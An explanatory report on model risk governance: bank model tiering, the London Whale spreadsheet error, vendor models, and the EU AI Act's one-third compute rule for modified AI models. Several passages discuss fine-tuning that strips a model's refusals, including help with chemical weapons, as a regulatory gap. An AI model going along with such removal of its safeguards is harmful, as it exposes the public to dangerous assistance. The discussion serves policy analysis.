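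A bank also has to decide how to tier a model that has several uses. Some banks assign a tier to each use and often apply the requirements of the highest tier. Kiritz and colleagues found that banks more commonly give the model a single tier based on all its uses, which makes a widely used model more likely to be placed in a high tier.

Dropping a tier matters because it can mean less frequent review. In RMA's survey, more than 90% of banks formally reviewed their highest-tier models once a year. If the bank in the example revalidates tier 1 models every year and tier 2 models every three years, a fault that appears just after a validation could last three years instead of one, unless routine monitoring catches it. Under the 2026 US guidance, validation generally comes before a model's first use, whatever its tier, but a bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it if the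 bank limits its use or monitors it more closely.

Tiering has not fully moved effort to where banks think it belongs. Risk.net reported its 2026 study of 44 banks under the headline *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*. This is the banks' own complaint, and firms are more likely to complain of too much review than too little. The study also found that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a tier 1 model.

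### Who sets the tier

The model's owner usually supplies the facts, such as the size of the portfolio and the number of users, and certifies them once a year. The model risk team runs the scorecard, and its head normally makes the final decision on the tier. Owners can challenge a tier and escalate the dispute. Kiritz and colleagues report that some banks let the head of model risk raise a tier but not lower it, which prevents a busy team from lowering tiers to reduce its own workload.

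A model's owner has a reason to prefer a lower tier, because a higher one means more work. MathWorks' *Under SR 26-2, Misclassification Is the New Model Risk* argues that a trading desk should never lower its own model's tier alone, and that borderline models should go in the higher tier because the rare mistake is so expensive. MathWorks sells modelling software to banks and benefits when they take model governance seriously, but the argument about costs is sound.

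British supervisors hold a model's owner accountable for getting its tier right, and ask for an independent reassessment of the tier and the information behind it at each validation. But a model wrongly placed in the bottom tier waits longest for validation, and so for the check that would move it up. Banks can avoid this delay by reviewing tiers on a separate schedule. Most of the banks that Kiritz and colleagues describe did so at least once a year, generally as part of the annual model review in the 2011 US guidance. The 2026 text drops that annual review. It calls for critical analysis by people with enough expertise, independence and standing to bring about changes, but doesn't specifically call for them to recheck tiers.

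### When many models share an assumption

A scorecard rates models one at a time, so it can miss a weakness that many of them share. US and British supervisors both ask banks to consider aggregate risk, the combined risk from all their models, including risk that arises when models depend on one another or share data, methods or assumptions.

Suppose a bank has 40 low-tier models, each covering $500 million of loans, and each misjudges losses by 1% of that amount, or $5 million. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel out, and the typical error in the total is $5 million × √40, or about $32 million. But if all 40 models use the same house-price forecast and it is too optimistic, they all underestimate losses, and the errors add up to $200 million. A single model covering the whole $20 billion would make the same error, but few banks would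 put it in a low tier.

Some scorecards give extra points to a model that uses another model's output or supplies its own to another model. This helps identify chains of models, but it can miss unconnected models that rely on the same assumption, such as a house-price forecast. To find those, a bank has to search its inventory by assumption. The British principles make this possible by asking banks to record each model's assumptions and keep a firm-wide inventory. The US guidance lets the level of detail vary, provided the inventory contains enough information to understand aggregate risk. A bank that records only the name and owner of its immaterial models would save some effort but could not search those models by assumption.

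### The $30 billion line

The US agencies also sort banks by size, aiming the 2026 guidance mainly at those with more than $30 billion in total assets. Tiers are relative to each bank's own inventory, so a tier 1 model at a bank with $1 billion in assets may affect less money than a tier 3 model at a bank with $1 trillion. Total assets give supervisors a way to compare banks that tiers do not.

The figure matches the upper limit that the OCC set out for community banks in September 2025. Some of these banks had misread the old guidance as requiring yearly validation, and the OCC acknowledged that some had set up their own modelling teams in case models from outside suppliers had problems. They evidently did not trust the old guidance's permission to do less where models posed less risk, and a dollar figure, though cruder, is much easier to rely on.

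Assets are still only a proxy for model risk, because they indicate how much money is at stake but not how far a bank relies on models to manage it. A $12 billion online lender that approves almost every loan by algorithm may have more model risk than a $40 billion bank whose branch managers know their borrowers. The agencies therefore made an exception for smaller banks with significant exposure to model risk, either because they use many complex models or because they do business outside traditional community banking. They did not quantify "significant" or set a procedure for deciding when the exception applies. The online lender will probably be the first to judge whether the exception covers it, and it has little incentive to decide that it does.

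The British regulator applies its principles only to banks with permission to use internal models for calculating capital. It had proposed to cover all banks, with lighter treatment for simpler ones, but chose this threshold partly because it had not decided which banks counted as simple when it published the final principles. The threshold reflects reliance on models better than total assets do, but it excludes a bank that lends entirely by algorithm and calculates its capital with the regulator's standard formulas.

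## Spreadsheets and other tools below the line

Every definition of a model excludes some tools, and at a bank many of those are spreadsheets. Banks group spreadsheets with other end-user tools, the small programs that staff build for their own work without the IT department. Spreadsheets are the hardest of these to classify because one file can hold anything from a column of totals to a full valuation model.

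People build spreadsheets because it is easy. ISG Research's *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013) reported that traders, analysts and risk managers kept using them, even with millions of dollars at stake, because they were easy to use. Spreadsheets are just as easy to change, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) described staff mistyping data, entering wrong formulas and adding new errors as a file circulates through a company.

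A spreadsheet can also become a model after a bank has classified it as a simple tool. Suppose a clerk builds a workbook that adds up yesterday's deposits, which no supervisor would call a model. A month later she adds a column that projects next month's deposits from the past year's trend, and the treasurer starts using it to decide how much cash to hold. The file now produces a statistical estimate, but its name and owner haven't changed, so nothing prompts anyone to classify it again.

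Even finding the files is difficult. In UK Finance's *Will you be caught out by PRA SS1/23?*, Simon Axon of the data company Teradata wrote that banks struggle to list all their models after 30 years of building and buying them. He suggested tracing the data to find the models that use it, which his company offers to help with. Tracing works poorly for spreadsheets because a number pasted from one file into another keeps no link to its source.

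### The London Whale

The best-known spreadsheet failure in banking happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits the bank had not lent out, also held a portfolio of credit derivatives meant to offset some of the bank's losses if borrowers defaulted. The value of these contracts depends on whether companies seem likely to repay their debts. One London trader, Bruno Iksil, held positions that grew so large that the press called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost $6.2 billion that year.

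JPMorgan's internal task force published a 130-page report on the losses in early 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report that March. *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z* (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick, 2014), a Yale case study, draws on both. According to the case study, senior executives told the office in December 2011 to shrink the portfolio while keeping trading costs down and preserving the chance of profiting from unexpected bankruptcies. Iksil proposed buying more protection against defaults by risky companies and paying for part of it by selling protection on safer ones. The portfolio instead tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion.

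The bank tracked the danger with value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose over a set period. If a portfolio's one-day VaR at 95% confidence is $100 million, the bank expects to lose more than that on about one day in 20. In January 2012 the office exceeded its own VaR limit for four days in a row, and the limit for the whole bank as well. On 30 January it switched to a new VaR model, and its reported VaR immediately appeared to fall by half.

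The new model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and staff had to copy and paste data from one to the next, according to the task force findings that New Statesman quoted from the blogger James Kwak. One formula was wrong. To measure how much a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

- intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
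- actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the intended formula gives 9.5%. The actual formula divides 10 by the sum, 210, and gives 4.8%. The result is always half of what it should be, because the sum of two numbers is twice their average. VaR depends on how much rates tend to move, so understating the movements made the portfolio look safer than it was.

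GlobalCapital's *Trust is the first casualty of VaR* reported that JPMorgan first published an average VaR of $67 million for the office for the first quarter of 2012, then restated it as $129 million under the old method. The two figures come from different models, which would probably have differed even without the formula error, so the gap can't be attributed to the error alone. The task force thought the error had probably halved measured volatility, but could not establish exactly how much it had lowered the VaR or when it was introduced.

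### How the model got through review

The VaR model met the definition of a model in the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, by then almost ten months old, because it applied statistical theory to market data to produce an estimate. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which checked such models, approved it.

The consultancy Calleam reproduces the task force's findings on that approval. The reviewers focused on the methodology and on test results that the investment office itself had supplied. They did not compare the new model's results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate. They noticed the spreadsheets and called the manual process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". They approved the model anyway, on condition that the office upgrade its systems to automate the calculation, but the office never did so.

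The reviewers examined and approved the theory but put off checking the spreadsheets that implemented it. Reviewers found the formula error only after the bank had decided to drop the new model, according to the task force appendix quoted by the podcast Dear Analyst.

### What the spreadsheet caused and what it did not

The traders did not use the spreadsheet to choose their trades. They had first used the strategy in 2011, and their run of losses began in January, before the office adopted the new model. The formula error also did not affect how they valued their positions. Zeissler and colleagues write that the traders made the losses look smaller by using whichever end of the range of quoted prices suited them, and that two internal reviews raised no objection. The bank later cut its reported revenue for the quarter by $660 million.

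The office had been over its VaR limit. The new model brought the figure back under the limit without anybody selling a position, and the error contributed to that drop. Trading then continued for another seven and a half weeks.

It is hard to say whether a correct VaR would have stopped the traders. They and their managers disregarded several other risk measures that quarter, so they might have disregarded this one too. But they did act on one limit, which capped the portfolio's projected loss if the cost of default protection rose by 10%. When Ina Drew, the head of the office, learned on 23 March that the traders had breached it, she halted trading immediately. A VaR figure twice as high might have led her to do so some weeks earlier, when the positions were smaller.

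By mid-April the strategy had lost more than $1 billion. The bank lost most of the rest over the remainder of the year, as it got out of positions that other investors knew about and traded against. If it had halted the strategy earlier, it would have had less to sell.

Governance failures contributed more to the loss than the formula did. The task force found that the office's risk committee met infrequently, some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders, and the new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the positions grew. With better governance, somebody would probably have asked why the reported risk had halved while the portfolio was growing. Regulators in the US and UK imposed $1.02 billion in penalties.

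### Controls for end-user tools

Banks control end-user tools with a few simple measures, and the JPMorgan case is a useful test of what each one can do.

A register lists the tools that matter, along with each one's owner, the decisions or reports that depend on it and the date of its last check. It is useful for a tool like the clerk's deposit forecast, which nobody outside her team has heard of. It would not have helped JPMorgan much, since the reviewers already knew about the spreadsheets.

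Change logs record who altered a file, when, and what they changed. With a log, the task force would have known when the wrong formula entered the calculation and therefore which VaR figures it had affected, though the log would not have prevented the error.

Access limits allow only named staff to edit the formulas, while other users can only enter data. This stops a colleague from overwriting a formula by accident. It doesn't protect against mistakes by the staff who can edit, and anyone who can save a copy under another name can usually get around it.

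A light review, in which a second person works through a few results by hand, is the control most likely to have caught JPMorgan's error. Anyone who recalculated a single rate change would have got twice the spreadsheet's answer. Running the old and new models side by side would have shown the sudden drop in VaR, but not the reason for it. Either check would have taken far less work than a full validation.

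The Model Review Group's remedy was automation, which would have removed the copying and pasting. But a programmer who copied the wrong formula into the new system would have made the error permanent and harder to see.

### What the 2026 exclusion removes

The Federal Reserve's 2026 definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic, and mentions spreadsheets only as an example of where such arithmetic is found. A sum is therefore outside the definition whether someone does it in Excel or in a programming language. JPMorgan's VaR spreadsheets would very likely still count as a model because they applied statistical theory.

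It is less clear where one calculation ends and the next begins. The faulty formula consisted of a subtraction, an addition and a division. Suppose the office had kept that step in a separate workbook and pasted the results into a second file that calculated the VaR. A reviewer who saw only the first workbook would find simple arithmetic and could reasonably exclude it. The definition covers a "method, system, or approach", which is a good reason to treat linked files as one model. But a bank that classifies its files one at a time could in good faith exclude the workbook containing the most important error.

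### The British expectation for material rules

In the 2023 text of *SS1/23*, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider extending parts of their model risk framework to complex rule-based methods that are not models but strongly influence business decisions. It defines those decisions broadly, to cover strategy, liquidity, financial reporting and anything else that affects a firm's soundness. The regulator had updated the text by August 2026.

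During the consultation, several banks objected that a broad reading could include calculations that nobody normally treats as models. They asked the Prudential Regulation Authority which methods it had in mind and which parts of the framework would apply to them. The regulator gave as examples electronic trading systems with many interdependent components and systems for detecting financial crime, and it left banks to decide which parts of the framework applied.

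The duty is weak, because a bank can consider applying the framework and decide not to. Its complexity condition also leaves the same gap as the 2026 US definition, since billions of dollars can depend on a very simple spreadsheet. *Staying Ahead* (2024), a guide for banks by the consultancy Broadstone, treats end-user tools and any method with offline spreadsheet calculations as covered. Broadstone sells help with compliance, so it has a commercial interest in this wider reading, but a bank that followed its advice would at least know which spreadsheets it relied on.

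### A register of things that are not models

Some banks keep a list of tools that they have judged not to be models. The tool's owner answers a few questions about what it does, the model risk team decides whether it is a model, and the bank records the decision and the reason for it. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, takes a similar approach to AI systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk.

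The entries might look like this:

| Tool (invented examples) | Why it is not a model | What depends on it | What would reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workbook that totals daily deposits | Adds up known figures | Daily cash report | Somebody adds a forecast |
| Rule that blocks card payments above $5,000 | Fixed rule with no theory behind it | Customers' access to their money | An analyst resets the limit using fraud statistics |
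| Workbook that calculates changes in rates | Simple arithmetic | The bank's VaR | Any change to the formula |

The last column makes the register more than a record, because the owner can see in advance which changes to report. The third column is also useful, because a reviewer who saw that the bank's VaR depended on a workbook of simple arithmetic would probably check the arithmetic, however the workbook was classified.

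A register also takes little staff time. If a bank has 5,000 such tools and each entry takes ten minutes, the register takes about 830 hours, or roughly half a year of one person's time. Examiners can then challenge the bank's classifications, and when supervisors change their definition, as the US agencies did in April 2026, the bank can search the register for tools it needs to reclassify.

An inventory that contains only what owners declare misses any tool whose owner never fills in the form. Banks can reduce this problem by tracing the numbers in important reports back to their sources.

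### The equivalent around an AI model

An AI model in use also has small components around it. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions. Tools are programs the model can call, such as a web browser or a payment service. Other software selects the documents the model reads, filters its answers and limits how long it can work without a person's approval. Staff can change most of these in minutes without retraining the model, so the changes don't affect whether the model is covered by a scope rule based on training compute.

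The consequences can still be large. Suppose a shop's AI agent handles 1,000 refund requests a day, wrongly approves 2% of them and can pay at most $50 each time. Its mistakes cost at most $1,000 a day. If somebody edits one line of a settings file to raise the limit to $5,000, the same mistakes could cost up to $100,000 a day, although the model is no more capable. An evaluator who tested only the model would miss this, much as JPMorgan's reviewers missed the formula because they concentrated on the methodology.

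Registering components according to what they allow the model to do would be more workable than registering every prompt, since developers reword prompts constantly. The register would include any tool that gives the model access to money, passwords or another company's systems, as well as any filter that blocks dangerous answers. It could omit a prompt that sets the tone of a greeting. Each entry would name an owner, the permissions granted and the version last tested, and a change in permissions would send the whole system back for review.

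Software teams commonly keep a history of every change to their code, which gives them an advantage over the bank clerk. But a reviewer can find a wrong division in a spreadsheet by reading the formula, whereas it is hard to predict what a reworded prompt will do without running the model. Teams therefore need to test each change to an AI system as well as log it, at least for the components on the register.

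## Models bought from or modified by another company

A bank answers to its supervisor for the models it buys as well as the ones it builds. If it buys a credit score from another company, it has to check that score like any other model, even if the vendor keeps the formula secret. The Federal Reserve wrote in 2011 that validation applied equally to in-house and purchased models. It kept the principle in 2026, while acknowledging that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology.

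Supervisors put the duty on users partly because they thought users caused many of the problems. When the 2011 guidance came out, Levonian of the OCC said that "most car accidents are the fault of the drivers, not the cars", and argued that many recent problems came from banks misusing models or governing them badly. The comparison is a little generous to vendors, since carmakers have to meet safety standards, while the bank guidance puts no duties on the companies that make the models.

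### What supervisors expect

| Expectation | US, 2011 | UK, 2023 | US, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | Bank should require design evidence, test results and a clear statement of limitations | Bank should have enough documentation to validate its own use | Bank should understand the design, development data and performance |
| Monitoring and outcome tests | Yes, using the bank's own results | Yes, using the bank's own results | Yes, without specifying whose results |
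| Customisation | Document and justify | General rules on model changes apply | Document, justify and evaluate |
| Plan for losing the model | Yes | Not mentioned; a separate statement covers outsourcing | Not mentioned |

The OCC (2011) gave the most detailed guidance, which it issued jointly with the Federal Reserve. It told banks that couldn't see a vendor's code to rely more on sensitivity analysis and benchmarking. Sensitivity analysis means changing an input and watching how the output responds. For example, a bank could score the same applicant with an income of $40,000 and then $60,000, and investigate if the higher income made the score worse. Benchmarking means comparing the model's results with those of a different model.

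A bank can also check a vendor's model without seeing its code, by comparing the predictions with what happened to the bank's own customers. Suppose a score predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default within a year, and 300 default instead of the expected 200. If borrowers default independently of one another, chance typically moves the count by about 14 either way (the square root of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), so it is a very poor explanation for 100 extra defaults. But the bank has to wait a year for the count, which doesn't show whether the formula is wrong, the vendor's data came from a different kind of borrower, or the economy turned bad for everyone.

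The Prudential Regulation Authority holds British banks to a harder standard, asking them to satisfy themselves that a vendor model has been validated as strictly as their own. During the consultation, banks said they could not always reproduce full documentation for a model they had bought. The regulator accepted that vendors don't have to disclose proprietary information, and settled for documentation detailed enough to validate the bank's own use of the model. A bank therefore has to satisfy itself about a model without any right to the evidence, and if the vendor refuses to share it, the bank can only decline to buy.

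The 2026 US text further weakens the bank's bargaining position. The 2011 text included an instruction to require developmental evidence, which a bank could show to a reluctant vendor. The new text describes what a bank should understand but contains no instruction to demand anything.

The 2026 text also drops the expectation that banks plan for losing a vendor's model. Under the 2011 guidance, banks were supposed to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and have a contingency plan in case the vendor closed, ended the contract or stopped supporting the product. The validation firm RiskSpan noted that a bank might be able to replace a simple application it understood with a spreadsheet, but that the requirement was much harder to meet for off-the-shelf models. Separate interagency guidance from 2023 still applies to suppliers of every kind. According to *Third-Party Business Continuity*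 (2026), it calls for banks to identify the suppliers that critical functions depend on and review their recovery plans before signing a contract. Those plans help a vendor restore service after an outage, but they are less useful if the vendor has gone out of business and nobody at the bank knows how its model worked.

### Where the user's duty breaks down

Small banks often have too little data to check the models they buy. Suppose a small bank uses the same credit score for 500 borrowers. It expects 10 defaults and sees 15, the same 50% excess that the larger bank found. Chance typically moves the count by about 3, so 15 defaults would not be very surprising even if the score were sound. If 50 such banks pooled their results, they would find 750 defaults where the score predicted 500. Chance would typically move that total by only about 22, so it would be obvious that the score was underestimating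 defaults.

The vendor is in the best position to pool those results. The 2011 guidance told banks to expect vendors to monitor their products' performance and disclose the findings to clients, but the 2026 guidance omits this expectation. Assessing aggregate risk doesn't replace it, because each bank looks only across its own models. Each of the 50 banks could reasonably call the score immaterial while together they used it for billions of dollars of loans. Most of them would also fall below the 2026 guidance's $30 billion threshold.

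Customers that share a vendor's model also lose it at the same time. If a vendor withdraws a score that 50 banks use, they all need a replacement in the same month, and a rival vendor may not be able to take on that many clients. A contingency plan that works for one bank can therefore fail if all 50 rely on it.

Dependence on vendors is probably growing. Grant Thornton, a consultancy that advises UK firms, writes that these firms increasingly choose vendor models because building and maintaining their own takes specialist skills. A bank that buys a model for this reason may also lack the skills to check it.

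Some purchased models never reach the inventory. A bank might buy mortgage-processing software that includes a small component for estimating house prices. The IT department tests whether the software runs, and nobody thinks of it as a model. A vendor can also add an estimating component in a routine update, years after the bank approved the purchase. Such models probably account for some of the gaps that Deloitte found in banks' inventories, though its survey figure doesn't separate purchased models from the rest.

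Vendors may also tell customers that a product is out of scope. The security company Proofpoint published a notice saying that the 2011 guidance on validating vendor products did not apply to its products because it did not build financial models. The 2011 definition of a model is broader than that and could cover a filter that estimates how likely an email is to be fraudulent. A bank may well decide that such a filter is immaterial, but it should decide for itself, because a vendor has an interest in sparing its customers a review.

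Shared validation would help with several of these problems. An outside expert could examine a vendor's method in confidence and give every client the results, so 50 banks wouldn't each have to ask the same questions. The 2026 guidance allows outside parties to validate vendor products. The British text already allows a limited version within corporate groups. A subsidiary can rely on its parent's validation of a shared model, but must verify that the data and assumptions suit its own business and that the validation was rigorous enough for the model's tier at the subsidiary. Independent banks would need to make the same checks, and somebody other than the vendor should choose the expert.

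### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act puts most of the duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market. Besides keeping records for regulators, the provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration requirements and training data. Banks would have found a similar list useful when dealing with vendors.

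A company that builds a product on another company's model is normally responsible for the resulting system but not for the model inside it. If the product is high-risk, such as a recruitment system, its provider will have substantial duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that legislators have postponed these duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses and August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Until then, product builders face much lighter rules, such as having to tell people they are talking to an AI system.

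A builder can become responsible for a model that it had no part in making. In its July 2025 guidelines on who has to comply, the European Commission (2025) treats a company as a model's provider if it puts the model into a product and sells that product in the EU after the model's developer has clearly excluded the EU from distribution. That company is in much the same position as a bank with a secretive vendor, except that its duties are legally enforceable.

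The line between a model and a system is blurred. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces many official definitions to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and finds that successive versions made the distinction less clear. It warns that this can cause difficulty when a law assigns different duties to models and systems. For example, a company might connect a model to a web browser and to a program that lets it work through long tasks. This changes what the model can do in practice, but the company has not retrained it, so the company has probably built a system without modifying the model.

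### The one-third rule

Companies also modify models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on new data. The AI Act does not specify when this makes a company the provider of the modified model. The European Commission says it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

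If the original model was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the threshold is one third of that, or about 1.3×10^25 FLOP. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would take about 15 days to reach it.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the high-impact capabilities that place it in that class. For other general-purpose models, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP.

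The table applies the rule to four invented modifications of the 3.8×10^25 model.

| Modification | Compute added (FLOP) | Line (FLOP) | Does the modifier become a provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large retraining on scientific data | 2×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | Yes |
| Somewhat smaller retraining | 1.2×10^25 | 1.3×10^25 | Not on compute alone |
| Retraining by a company that cannot learn or estimate the original figure | 5×10^24 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |
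| Fine-tuning that removes the model's refusals | 2.5×10^19 | 1.3×10^25 | Not on compute alone |

The second company adds more than 10^25 FLOP. If it had used that much compute to train a new general-purpose model, the Act would have presumed that the model had high-impact capabilities. Because the company started from an even larger model, it stays below the threshold for becoming a provider. The third company adds less than half as much compute but becomes a provider because the original developer kept its compute figure private. If that figure became public, the threshold would rise nearly fourfold and the company would fall below it.

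The Commission made the line relative because the same fine-tuning takes more compute on a larger model. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's size multiplied by the amount of training data. Under a fixed line, a company could be covered for modifying a large model but not for doing the same work on a small one. When a company retrains the whole model, size cancels out and the rule compares only the amounts of training data. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the modifier would have to train on more than 5 trillion to cross the line.

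That is a sensible way to find companies that have largely rebuilt a model, but a poor way to find dangerous changes. The fourth modification in the table uses 10 million tokens, less than a millionth of the original data, and would occupy the 10,000-chip cluster for about 2.5 seconds. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, describe the kind of change it could make, in which one company might override another's training of a model to refuse requests for help with acquiring chemical weapons. They also point out that a modifier can raise the risk unintentionally by improving a legitimate ability that somebody else can misuse.

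The Commission could still treat such a modifier as a provider, since the compute figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes whether systemic risk changes significantly. This seems unlikely, because the Commission writes in its FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they cross the one-third line. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so most companies will probably treat the one-third line as the rule.

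The Commission expected few modifiers to meet the criterion in 2025 and described it as mainly forward-looking. Those that meet it need to document only their modification and the data they used for it. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and its new provider must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties for such models.

### Who answers for smaller changes

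According to the law firm Orrick, neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) interprets this to mean that the original provider remains responsible unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. But the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have changed, so the provider may be responsible for a modification it doesn't know about. Banks, by contrast, are responsible for choices that the vendor made and will not explain.

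Small modifications can also add up. A company that retrains the 3.8×10^25 FLOP model three times, using 5×10^24 FLOP each time, has used 1.5×10^25 in total, which would put it over the line if the Commission counted the three together. The guidelines do not specify whether it would, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total. If three different companies each made one of those changes, each building on the last, every company's own running total would stay under the line.

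Original developers can fill part of the gap with contracts. Orrick suggests requiring customers to report modifications, allow audits and pay for fines they cause. A developer can do more when customers fine-tune a model through its own online service. It keeps the weights, the numbers set by training that determine how the model behaves, so it can inspect the new training data and test the result before the customer uses it. The Commission says control of the weights may be important in deciding who made a modification.

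### Openly released models

These controls mostly disappear when a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot see what people do with their copies or withdraw them if it later finds a fault. Strict contract terms can also raise its compliance costs, because the Act exempts openly licensed models from some duties only if people may freely use, modify and share them. The Commission does, however, allow reasonable restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence will do little to deter an anonymous user who wants help with a crime, though it may deter a company with a reputation to protect.

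The exemption removes the duties to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to provide information to companies that build on the model. Those companies get the weights, so they can test the model much more closely than a bank can test a vendor's secret formula. But they may lack a description of how the developer tested the model and where it found weaknesses. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, so a developer that releases one openly keeps its full duties, including assessing and reducing the model's risks throughout its life. The developer can do much less of that work after release than before.

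### What each approach misses

A developer might release a model that readily gives dangerous advice about chemicals. EU law requires the developer of a systemic-risk model to look for this fault and reduce the risk. If the developer still controls the model, it can fix the fault once for every customer. Under the banking approach, a thousand customers would each have to find the fault, with less information and less money than the developer, and none would have a duty to warn the others.

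In the second case, the developer's model is sound but a customer removes its refusals by fine-tuning. The bank guidance handles this case better. Under it, a bank is expected to document, justify and evaluate its customisation of a vendor model, however little computing the customisation used. The expectation would not apply to a US bank that fine-tuned a language model, because the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI. The change would fall below the EU's one-third threshold, and responsibility might rest with a developer that knew nothing about it.

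The banking approach depends on customers that supervisors can identify and that want to avoid losses. It would work reasonably well for a hospital or an insurer that fine-tunes a model for its own use, but it would do nothing about somebody who deliberately removes a model's refusals, because that person will not report the change.

Williams and colleagues favour regulating the original developers first, which are generally well resourced, and requiring them to limit the risks from later modifications. For modifiers, they recommend voluntary guidance, with targeted legal duties if modifiers can still raise risks to an unacceptable level. Their main worry about regulating modifiers directly is that there are so many, from individuals to large corporations. That justifies keeping the duties light, but it doesn't justify having none below the one-third line. A business that sells a modified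 model could record what it changed and rerun the original safety tests at a modest cost, provided the developer shares those tests. For models with public weights, such a rule would catch careless businesses but not determined criminals, so the developer's testing before release has to account for how people could modify the model afterwards.

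## How banks have avoided supervisory lines

A bank may face lighter supervision because of an honest judgment. Two competent teams can disagree about whether a cash forecast is complex or how likely a borrower is to default, and one answer will happen to mean less work. The bank may instead have avoided stricter supervision lawfully, by choosing the answer that led to less oversight or by rearranging its business, or it may have knowingly misreported something.

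A supervisor usually sees only the result, which looks the same whether or not the error was honest. Researchers therefore look at the direction of the errors. Honest errors should fall on both sides of the truth, whatever the bank stands to gain. If the errors mostly favour the bank and get larger when it has more to gain, incentives are probably affecting them, although that doesn't prove anybody lied.

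| Line | How a bank gets to the lighter side | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition and tier of a model | Calls it a calculator, splits it or scores it low | Weak, mainly practitioners' testimony | It probably happens, but how often and why is unclear |
| Capital set by the bank's own models | Reports lower risk | Strong, from three large statistical studies | Incentives reduce reported risk; deliberate misreporting is plausible but unproven |
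| Asset thresholds | Stays just below | Strong, from several studies of bank sizes | Lawful avoidance |

### Keeping a model off the list

*5 Model Classification Blind Spots to Watch in 2026* (Wendel, 2026) reports that banks often leave spreadsheet models, scenario calculators, rule engines and new AI tools out of their model inventories, sometimes without documenting a reason. Wendel wrote the article for Experian, which sells credit data and analytics to banks, and based it on an interview with Mark Longman, a director of analytics and regulatory technology. Longman described teams that deploy AI without telling the model risk staff, creating a "shadow model inventory". Wendel also warns that banks can give similar models different tiers as more reviewers share the work.

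None of this requires a bad motive. A team that builds a calculator may never ask whether it is a model, and reviewers who choose different tiers may simply disagree. But MathWorks warns that banks will have to answer the criticism that they moved models down a tier to save work. It also worries that the exception for urgent use before validation could become the easiest route for any desk short of time. These are a vendor's predictions about the April 2026 guidance, and MathWorks reports no actual cases.

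The closest thing to a documented case of avoidance is an anonymous bank, described by Kiritz and colleagues, that excluded all its non-statistical models to reduce its validators' workload. One bank is not enough to show how common the practice is. Deloitte found that many inventories are incomplete, but that finding does not explain why the models are missing. US examiners generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, so outsiders would struggle to count such cases even if examiners found many.

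Bundling models can reduce scrutiny, just as splitting them can. If a bank registers twelve regional default models as one "platform" and its validators test only two of them, a bad model among the other ten can be approved untested. Banks can have sound technical reasons for either bundling or splitting, so an examiner can rarely establish the motive from a single case.

An examiner could learn more from a bank's whole inventory of models. If a scorecard puts models with at least 75 points in tier 1, honest scoring should normally produce about as many models with 73 or 74 points as with 75 or 76. If a bank has 30 models just below the line and 6 just above it, somebody is probably adjusting the scores. Economists have used much the same test on banks' assets.

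### When a bank's own model sets its capital

Capital is the owners' money in a bank, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The Basel Committee, a group of supervisors from many countries, sets international capital standards. Its first standard, in 1988, sorted loans into a few broad groups and set a fixed capital requirement for each, so a bank generally needed $8 of capital for a $100 loan to a company, however safe the company was. A later standard, Basel II, which took effect in Germany in 2007, let approved banks use their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default. A lower estimate usually meant the bank needed less capital.

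This gives a bank a clear reason to underestimate risk. Researchers can check whether it does by comparing its estimates with later defaults and trading losses.

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) found that banks' estimates of default risk were 22–29% lower when the estimates affected capital requirements than when they did not. The data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 adopted internal models, which supervisors approved one portfolio at a time over several years. During the changeover, a bank's estimates determined its capital requirement for some loans but not for others, so the researchers could compare both kinds of estimate for the same company in the same year.

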